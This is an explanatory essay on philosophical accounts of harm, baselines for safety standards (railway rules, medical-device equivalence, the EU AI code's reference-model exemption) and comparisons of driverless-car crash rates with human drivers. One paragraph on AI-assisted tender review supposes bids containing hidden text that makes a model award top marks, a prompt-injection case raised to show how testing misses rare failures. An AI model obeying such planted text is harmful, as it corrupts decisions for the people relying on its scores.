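The account compares two courses that one person's life could take. Broome uses this comparison to explain why death is bad, and also gives an everyday example. Suppose you win a lottery, but a computer fault stops you from hearing about it or getting the prize. The fault is bad for you, even though you never feel any worse, because you would have enjoyed the money.

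The counterfactual account has trouble with what philosophers call pre-emption, where one threat causes a harm that a second would otherwise have caused. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case from Ben Bradley in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack and, a millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him and he would have been no better off, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe. The same problem affects the argument that a chatbot's dangerous advice does no harm if people could have found it elsewhere. If a chatbot tells someone that a fatal dose is the normal one and they take it, the answer harmed them, even if a website would have given the same figure a minute later.

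Failing to benefit someone causes the opposite problem. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, though Batman only failed to do him a favour. Bradley considered both problems very serious and concluded that philosophers should replace the notion of harm with notions that cause fewer problems.

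Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, responds that claims about what would have happened always depend on context, so claims about harm do too. Norcross (2005), in *Harming In Context*, builds a whole theory on this dependence. In a case that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than if the Joker had sprayed both eyes, but worse off than if the Joker had left him alone. On Norcross's view, there is no further fact about whether the Joker *really* harmed Batman. When people say that he did, the context of the conversation determines the alternative, here presumably leaving Batman alone, and what they say is true relative to that alternative.

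If Norcross is right, every claim that something is harmless is incomplete until the context supplies an alternative to compare it with. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, rejects this and defends the standard account, on which an act can simply harm someone. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds it difficult to say which alternative a context picks out, and prefers to state the contrast without treating one alternative as the appropriate one. Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, answers that this position is quite close to his own. In practice, listeners don't have to guess the contrast if it is stated. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues that the counterfactual account can't explain why harm matters to what people should do, and that neither context nor explicit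 contrasts will fix this.

### Harm as a bad state

Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman explain harm without comparing how well off people are with how well off they would otherwise have been. In Shiffrin's example, a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. The woman is far better off than she would have been, but Shiffrin holds that the rescue also harmed her, because a broken arm is a bad state to be in whatever the alternative was. For Harman, causing somebody pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death is enough to harm them.

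Such views have an advantage where the counterfactual account has nothing to compare. Suppose a couple knowingly conceive a child who will have a painful disease, and would have had a different child if they had waited. This child's only alternative was not to exist, so it is hard to say that the child would have been better off. Harman can still say that the parents harmed the child, because the child is in pain. Similarly, someone could call a product harmless if it never puts anyone into a state on Harman's list, without asking what its users would otherwise have bought.

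*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives two objections to defining harm as causing a bad state. First, the word "cause" still involves comparison, since formal methods for finding causes consider what would have happened without them. Second, a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's money does harm, although owning half a jackpot isn't a bad state.

The reply about causes is weaker than it seems. Deciding whether the rescuer broke the woman's arm requires asking whether it would have broken anyway, but not whether she would have been better off. The stolen jackpot shows that Harman's list leaves out some harms, but this is no objection if the list gives only sufficient conditions for harm. Death is a harder case, because if Broome is right that it is bad only because staying alive would have been better, then at least one item on the list depends on a comparison.

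### A formula with a default action

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into mathematics. Suppose that someone takes action *a* and the outcome is *y*, which has value U(*y*) for the person affected. To measure the harm, one also has to choose a default action, *d*, as the alternative. Leaving out some background variables, the formula is:

harm(a, y) = Σ P(y* under d | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

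The sum runs over every outcome *y\** that the default action might have had. P is the probability that the default would have led to *y\**, given what actually happened. The last term is how much better *y\** would have been for the person, or zero if it would have been worse, so cases where the action left the person better off don't offset cases where it left them worse off. A matching formula measures benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected value of the action minus that of the default.

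Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but everyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died without it. Treatment 2 kills 20 of every 100 patients, and 10 of those 20 would have recovered untreated. With no treatment as the default, and with survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

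Now suppose that clinical guidelines require treatment 1, making it the default. The table extends the example to this case, assuming that a patient's response to one treatment is independent of their response to the other and of whether they would recover untreated. Each harm figure is the number of patients, out of 100, who die but would have lived under the default.

| Action | Survivors | Harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is treatment 1 |
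|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 10 | 16 |

Treatment 1 would have cured 60% of the 50 patients who die untreated, which gives the 30 in the top row. The 16 in the bottom row are 80% of the 20 patients whom treatment 2 kills. Although the patients, drugs and deaths are the same in both columns, a doctor who leaves patients untreated does no harm by the first default and more harm by the second than a doctor who gives treatment 2.

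The results for the golf clubs are intuitive. If the default is that the owner keeps the clubs, keeping them does no harm. If the person asking for the clubs has paid for them and the person keeping them is a shop clerk, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them does a harm of 1. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default. They think that "was it harmful?" has no definite answer without one, just as the answer to "was the treatment effective?" depends on what the treatment is compared with.

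They also used the formula to choose doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. Lowering the dose slightly from the most effective level cut the expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

Under the formula, the default action can never do harm. Beckers and colleagues object with the case of a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. They argue that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, but the formula gives zero harm if the default is to follow the guidelines. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient wants to know what would have happened without it, so the default should be no treatment. The formula then counts the prescription as harmful, but the default depends on how the question is worded.

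### A definition with a default level of wellbeing

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead, which is a level of wellbeing for the person affected. On their definition, an action harms someone when two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, that alternative wouldn't have led to something even worse.

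The first condition deals with failures to benefit. Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so his default is having none, and he is no worse off than that. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, his default could be higher, and Batman would then harm him by keeping the clubs. A customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a European country where they don't.

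The second condition deals with pre-emption because its test for causes lets us hold some facts as they actually were when we consider what would have happened otherwise. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, who was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues get the same kind of result by ignoring certain causal paths, such as the one by which an earlier robbery prevents a later one. Beckers and colleagues complain that this leaves analysts too free to pick the paths that give the answer they want.

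Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car that meets a stationary car on a motorway. Hitting it would severely injure the passenger, Bob (utility 0). The self-driving car steers into the safety fence, which injures him less (utility 0.5). Being unhurt has a utility of 1. If the default utility is also 1, steering into the fence harmed Bob, because it caused an injury that left him below the default. The harm wasn't strict, because doing nothing would have been worse. But if Bob is right that he could have swerved to safety had the car warned him, there was a better alternative and the harm was strict. If someone argued that a person in Bob's position could expect nothing better than a minor injury, and so set the default at 0.5, Bob would not be below it and the car would not have harmed him.

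A default utility resembles a fixed limit, since one can check whether Bob is below it without considering any alternative. Beckers and colleagues explain why being below the default isn't enough to show harm. Some diseases allow only temporary relief, so even a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of a long and healthy life, but the surgeon hasn't harmed the patient, because nothing better was possible. The second condition, which is comparative, excludes such cases.

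Richens and colleagues argue that a default utility gives the wrong result when two people are involved. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Eve then robs him, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Eve's robbery counts as harm only if Bob's default utility is higher than the utility of being robbed. But then the definition implies that Alice harmed him too, because he is below the default and would have been better off if she had given him the clubs. With default actions, one can say that Alice's default is to keep her clubs and Eve's is to leave Bob alone, so only Eve departs from hers. Beckers and colleagues do let the default utility vary with the context, but that doesn't obviously help when Alice and Eve act in the same context.

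Both groups regard the need to choose a default as a strength, because the choice shows where people disagree. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an AI system to look for brain tumours in scans. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. Even if the family and the hospital agree that a human doctor would probably have found the tumour, the family can say that the hospital did harm because the patient should have been alive. The hospital can reply that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy.

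## Should safety mean staying under a fixed limit or being no worse than an existing system?

People who write safety rules can require a new system to keep its risk below a stated number or to be no worse than something already in use. The family and the hospital in the brain-tumour case face much the same choice of standard.

### Absolute and relative safety

Under both kinds of rule, a safe thing may still carry some risk. The encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering* uses "absolute safety" for the stricter meaning, freedom from all danger, which it describes as common in everyday speech. Engineers can achieve only relative safety, in which harm is unlikely but possible. "Relative" here means that safety comes in degrees, not that a relatively safe bridge must be safer than some other bridge.

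The US Supreme Court took the engineers' side in 1980, in a case about workers' exposure to benzene. The leading opinion held that "safe" doesn't mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. The judges wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant. They didn't compare either risk with that of a rival product.

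Absolute safety is still useful as a goal. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted the long-term aim that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in traffic. Road deaths fell 59%, from 541 that year to 221 in 2019. Swedish roads are still not absolutely safe, and the aim gives officials no reason to stop improving them.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Safety Is an Inherently Inconsistent Concept* (2012) that people's expectations of the word "safety" can't all be met at once. If he is right, a regulator can't determine what "safe" requires from the word's meaning alone, and has to choose a standard and write it down.

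In the earlier *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), Niklas Möller, Hansson and Martin Peterson accept both an absolute and a relative concept of safety but deny that safety is simply low risk. Risk usually combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take a definition of this kind from an international guide to safety standards. Möller, Hansson and Peterson add a third element, the uncertainty of the estimates.

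Suppose two models both give harmful replies to 2% of test prompts, but one was tested on 50 prompts and the other on 10,000. The first model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 11%, and the second's from about 1.7% to 2.3%. On the three-part view, the second model is safer, even though the best estimate of risk is the same for both. One could object that this confuses safety with evidence of safety, since publishing a trial of a drug doesn't make the drug less dangerous. But a regulator has only the evidence to go on, and there are usually years of records for an old system and only weeks of tests for its replacement. Equal estimates may therefore not be enough to show that the new system is no worse.

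Engineers already take precautions against dangers they can't estimate. *Safe Design* recommends starting with "inherently safe design", which means removing dangers from a process as far as possible. For example, replacing a flammable solvent with water prevents solvent fires in a factory, even if no one can estimate how likely a spark was.

### Three rules from the railways

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes three ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable, associated with France, Britain and Germany. The French rule, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as existing systems that do the same job. If an old metro line with a million regular passengers has four deaths a year and engineers expect three on its replacement, the new line passes. Because the rule applies to overall risk,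 the line could pass even if fires became more common, as long as falls onto the track decreased enough to make up for it.

GAMAB becomes stricter as technology improves, since the next line will have to cause no more than three deaths a year. But it also depends on how safe the old line was. If the old line had killed 50 people a year, a replacement that killed 49 would pass.

Britain's ALARP rule, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", compares a system with safer versions of itself. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner's death in a roadway collapse, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. So if platform doors would prevent two of the new metro line's three deaths without grossly disproportionate cost, the line fails the test without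 them, however dangerous the old line was. Sassoon and Toledo's theory of "clean" and "full" also compares a thing with other states it could be in, but under ALARP only the states that pass this cost test count.

British regulators combine fixed limits with a requirement to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP matters mostly for risks between those levels.

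The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, produces a number from background death rates. The 1999 edition of EN 50126 counts deaths connected with sport, do-it-yourself work, machinery and transport, and leaves out illness and congenital conditions. In developed countries, it puts this rate at its lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, at about 2 deaths a year for every 10,000 people. A new transport system must not add significantly to it. A common way of making this precise is to assume that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and to allow each system a twentieth of the background rate:

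limit = 0.0002 ÷ 20 = 0.00001, or 1 death a year per 100,000 people exposed

Under the German rule, a metro line with a million regular passengers who share the risk evenly may have up to ten deaths a year. The line with three deaths passes, and so does its predecessor with four. The line with 49 deaths fails, although GAMAB would allow it. But the German rule would let a company replace the line with three deaths with one that has nine, which GAMAB would forbid.

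### Does a fixed limit hide a comparison?

An engineer can apply the limit of 1 in 100,000 without knowing how safe any other railway is, but the limit itself comes from a comparison with the dangers people already face. If the background rate fell by half, the same calculation would give 1 in 200,000. If people were also exposed to 40 technical systems instead of 20, the limit would fall by half again.

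A limit can come from a comparison and still be applied without one. French scientists in the 1790s based the metre on the distance from the North Pole to the equator, but people who measure a table today aren't comparing it with the Earth. Similarly, "1 in 100,000" works as a fixed limit once a regulator has written it down, whatever comparison led to it. If the regulator instead recalculated the number every year from the latest death rates, the rule would be a continuing comparison with background danger.

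The limit's origin still matters when judging whether the limit is a good one. The German calculation assumes that adding 5% to a child's risk of accidental death is acceptable because the increase is small compared with the existing risk. Twenty new systems, each exactly at the limit, would together double that risk. Someone could accept all the figures and still ask why the existing risk should justify adding more.

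German law has a related idea called "general life risk". According to the dissertation *‘General Life Risk’ in German Security Law*, the term is used as a synonym for acceptable risk and is associated with risks that are natural, uncontrollable or socially accepted, and with weighing costs against benefits. These are different reasons for accepting a risk. A lightning strike and a faulty signal might kill the same number of people, but only the lightning strike is natural and largely uncontrollable.

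Whether society uses a fixed limit may depend on how it sees the people at risk. *The Concept of "Acceptable Risk" Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021) contrasts setting risk levels in advance, as in aviation, rail and medicine, with treating the current risk as acceptable because people seem to accept it. Regulators seem to set levels in advance for people who are passively exposed, such as airline passengers, but have traditionally treated road users as active participants who accept the current risk. The chapter argues that most road users are better seen as passive victims of the safety solutions they are given. On that view, people put up with the present death rate but may never have consented to it, and using it as a baseline assumes that they did.

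### Approval by resemblance

US law lets companies sell many medical devices without directly proving that they are safe. Under rules dating from 1976, a company can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question.

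A predicate may itself have reached the market as the equivalent of an older device, in a chain going back to products sold before May 28, 1976, which had usually gone on sale without an official safety review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court observed that the process focused on equivalence, not safety. It noted that regulators spent an average of about 20 hours on an equivalence review, compared with 1,200 hours on a full review.

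*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain from DePuy's ASR XL hip through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades, back to metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. DePuy recalled its hip in 2010, when British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. Heneghan and colleagues (2017) similarly found that the clearances of 61 vaginal mesh devices ultimately relied on products from 1985 and 1996.

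Two case histories can't show how often this goes wrong, but Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied recalls more broadly and found that devices with the most serious type of recall were about six times as likely as matched devices to have relied on a predicate with the same type of recall. This doesn't prove that faults passed from the predicates to the later devices.

Risk can build up over a long chain of devices if each is shown only to be not noticeably less safe than its predicate. If each device is 5% riskier than the one before, and the tests are too small to detect a 5% difference, the twentieth new device will be about 2.7 times as risky as the original. This couldn't happen if each device really were at least as safe as its predicate. Comparing every device directly with the original would reveal the accumulated increase, though it wouldn't show that the original was safe.

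A committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that clearing a device as equivalent to an existing one doesn't establish that it is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the system. The committee said it wasn't suggesting that devices already on the market were unsafe. Equivalence is a reasonable argument for a slightly altered syringe, since doctors have used syringes for well over a century and know how they fail. The argument is much weaker when the existing device is obscure, discontinued or poorly tested.

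### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

The European Union uses approval by resemblance for some advanced AI models. Its voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* helps developers comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers "systemic risks", including help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Under this chapter, a developer must define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, which partly addresses the concern raised by Möller, Hansson and Peterson.

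These levels resemble fixed limits, but each developer chooses its own. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that regulators are enforcing definitions that they have little power over and that are hard to compare. The paper proposes that developers publicly disclose such choices, but it would not dictate what they choose.

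A developer can avoid some of its duties by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. To serve as the reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
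2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this knowledge when the developer built the model itself.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
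2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. There is no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable ground to think that the risk has materially increased.

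The developer must again leave a margin for measurement error and missing information. If the new model qualifies, several duties become lighter.

| Ordinary duty | Change for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | The developer may rely on its own tests |
| Give independent evaluators free access to the released model | No duty to give this access |
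| Update the report on a leading model at least every six months | No routine six-monthly update, if the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified |
| Publish a summary of the model's safety report where needed to manage the risks | No duty to publish it |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework where needed to manage the risks | No duty to publish it, if all the company's models qualify |

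The developer must still assess the new model and explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on the full set of duties. US device law has no such automatic requirement, and recalling a predicate device doesn't by itself undo the clearances that relied on it.

The benchmark condition is mostly about ability. A model that knows less about viruses than its predecessor is less dangerous in one way, but it could also be more willing to share what it knows. The third condition covers that possibility only if the developer knows about the change or has reason to suspect it. But the duties that no longer apply include outside testing, which is one way a developer might find out.

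The starting point has the same weakness as the 1976 rule for medical devices, because a model already on sale when the chapter appeared can be a reference without having been through the full assessment, provided it meets the other two conditions. The chapter also doesn't explicitly rule out chains, in which a model that skipped outside testing because it resembled an older one becomes the reference for a newer one. However, such a model might not count as having completed the full assessment, and then it couldn't be a reference.

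A separate exemption does not require the comparator to be safe. Developers need not follow the chapter's rules on protecting a model from theft if that model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, presumably because thieves would gain little from stealing a model worse than one they can get for free.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives July 10, 2025 as the publication date and lists no later amendment. The chairs of the code's safety and security chapter had recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The main change in 2026 was in enforcement. The AI Office gained its powers on August 2 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's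 first requests for information*. It may find the answers hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they assess biological risks.

### An AI reviewer in place of a human one

Sometimes nobody can say how risky the existing system is, because there are no agreed right answers against which to check it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, discuss an organisation in which two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. If their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point, a third person resolves the disagreement. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two reviewers with a language model. Chen and colleagues define the marginal risk of doing so as:

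marginal risk = R(new system) − R(existing system)

*R* is a list of risks that includes errors, unfairness, security failures and loss of privacy. Evaluators can't measure *R* directly without right answers, but they can instead check how consistent each system is when they repeat or reword a question, how capable it is, and how well it does in contests such as trying to get the other system to change its answer. One system ranks above the other only if it is no worse on any selected dimension and better on at least one. This is stricter than GAMAB, which allows an improvement in one area to make up for a decline in another.

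Like other arguments from "no worse than the existing system", this one works only if the existing system is acceptable, and Chen and colleagues assume without argument that the risk from two human reviewers is tolerable. They acknowledge that organisations often accept a system because it hasn't yet failed badly or because they have nothing better. They also warn that people in the organisation may resist any test that could cast doubt on the human reviewers, so it is convenient to assume that the risk is tolerable.

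Lee and colleagues use this kind of comparative reasoning in a safety case for a government system that helps evaluate tenders (companies' bids for public contracts). In a test on 200 synthetic cases, the difference between AI-assisted review and pairs of human reviewers was 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This is some evidence that the AI-assisted process wouldn't greatly change the scores.

An average error of 0.2 points is less reassuring if the errors on individual bids are much larger. If a model scored half the bids 1 point too high and the other half 0.6 points too low, its average error would also be 0.2 points, but many contracts could go to the wrong company. Testing can also miss rare failures. If 1 bid in 100 contained hidden text that made the model give it top marks, a random sample of 200 real bids would have a 13% chance of including no such bids. Synthetic bids will include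 such text only if somebody thinks to add it.

Even perfect agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right. Two reviewers may both favour well-known companies or polished writing, and a model trained on their past scores may learn to do the same. Chen and colleagues warn that comparisons based on agreement may be invalid when one system has learned from the other's data.

More agreement can even make the process less safe. Suppose two human reviewers each wrongly pass 10% of unsuitable bids, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of the unsuitable bids, and only 1% will get past both. If a model that exactly copies one reviewer's judgement replaces the other reviewer, the two will always agree, so nobody will call in the third reviewer and 10% of unsuitable bids will get through. To detect this, the government would have to plant known faults, such as forged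 certificates, in some of the test bids and count how many each pair missed.

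## What is being compared when a driverless car is called safer than a human driver?

There are good data on how often people crash cars, from police reports and government estimates of how far people drive. US companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The robotaxi company Waymo also publishes its mileage, so anyone can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. But "a human driver" could mean the average driver, a sober one, someone in a new car or a hypothetical driver who never looks away from the road, and the size of the difference depends on which one is chosen.

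Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares them with all passenger vehicles that people drive on ordinary streets in those areas, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The method follows a 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered the first 56.7 million miles. Kusano and Scanlon work at Waymo.

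| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

These intervals allow only for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes and treat the human rates as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo had only about three such crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

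The size of the reduction varies with the type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes instead of 169. Rear-end crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human baseline. Waymo's cars have about half as many of these crashes per mile as human drivers, but the shares alone could make them look unusually prone to them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares shares of crash types. This method works for companies that don't publish their mileage, but it can't show whether their cars crash less often than people do.

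### Counting the same crashes on the same streets

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the true number 1.47 times the police count (1 ÷ 0.68). Waymo applies this correction to the human rate for injuries. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't apply it to the comparisons for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

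A subtler mistake is to count crashes on one side and crashed vehicles on the other. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so 3.3 is the matching national figure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles, which counts a collision between two cars once. Comparing a robotaxi company's rate with such a figure would understate human drivers' crash rate by more than 40%.

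Streets also differ in how dangerous they are. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe a way to adjust the human rate to the places where the driverless cars go. In simplified form:

human baseline = Σ wᵢ × hᵢ

The adjusted baseline is Σ wᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the human crash rate in area *i* and wᵢ is the share of the driverless cars' miles in that area. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 80% of their driving downtown, the adjusted baseline is 5.2. A robotaxi company with 4 crashes per million miles would then have a crash rate 43% above the human average for the city, but 23% below the human rate on the same mix of streets.

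The adjustment doesn't account for time of day. Crash rates tend to be higher late at night, but the mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo can't compare its cars with people driving at the same hour.

### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with unreported crashes differently. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers. They read the accounts of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted the 22% of crashes for which their answer was "yes" or "maybe".

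Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though chance could explain that difference.

They found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, but this is weak evidence that the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so a fleet that was only as safe would have none about a third of the time. Injuries are also harder to compare than crashes, because nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt.

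The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' figures give 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, since its figure would be about 4.6 without it. Most of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. With Waymo's baseline, its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. In the independent count, the reduction was about 76% for injury crashes and 35% for all reportable crashes.

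Neither analysis shows that driverless cars in general are safer than people, because driverless systems differ greatly and nearly all the evidence about rates comes from one company. The independent researchers also judged that 41 crashes may have been reportable among driverless cars run by Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023. They couldn't calculate a comparable rate for Cruise because they had no matching mileage.

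### Sober drivers, new cars and an attentive model

All these human rates include people who were drunk, drowsy, speeding or looking at a phone. Waymo uses them to show how its cars change the status quo. Testing whether the cars drive as well as a person can would require a rate for sober, attentive drivers, but nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive in that state.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of comparison group could matter. Suppose impaired or distracted people do 5% of all driving and crash ten times as often per mile as sober, attentive drivers. If the average for all drivers is 4.06 crashes per million miles, the rate for sober, attentive drivers is 2.80. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would then be 54% below theirs, compared with 68% below the average.

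Insurance records allow a comparison with newer cars, which tend to have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. For property damage claims, the figures were 88% and 86%. The two injury figures imply that the newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims per mile than the overall population. That difference is much smaller than the one between Waymo and either group.

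Taxi and ride-hailing drivers may be the fairest comparison for robotaxis because they do the same job, but Waymo says there are no public data on their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. Cruise compared its cars with ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Researchers estimated from 5.6 million miles of driving that these drivers crashed once every 15,414 miles. That rate, 65 crashes per million miles, is about 16 times the police-reported rate in the independent Waymo study, presumably because it includes minor bumps that nobody would report. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the estimate for relying on some assumptions that weren't conservative.

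Finally, Waymo compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. In 2022 Waymo published simulations based on a small set of real fatal crashes, in which the model and Waymo's software each took the place of a driver who had to react to somebody else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This lead is much narrower than any of the reductions in real crash rates, but the simulations tested only how well each responded to an emergency.

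### Tesla's averages

Most of Tesla's published comparisons are about driver assistance, which requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. For the last quarter of 2021, Tesla reported one crash every 4.31 million miles with its Autopilot system on and one every 1.59 million miles in Teslas without it. It gave the US average as one every 484,000 miles. Compared with that average, Autopilot looks about nine times as safe.

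The main criticism is that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose human drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 elsewhere, and do 30% of their driving on motorways. Their average is 1.55. A system with the same crash rate as humans on each type of road, but which does 90% of its driving on motorways, will average 0.65. It will seem to prevent 58% of crashes, even though it prevents none.

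The comparison has other problems. Teslas are newer than the average American car. A human was also supervising Autopilot, so the result describes a person and a machine working together. Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while its US average is close to total US mileage divided by all police-reported crashes, many of which set off no airbag. Comparing Autopilot with Teslas driven without it removes some of the difference between vehicles, but not the difference between roads. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) discusses changes in how Tesla groups its figures.

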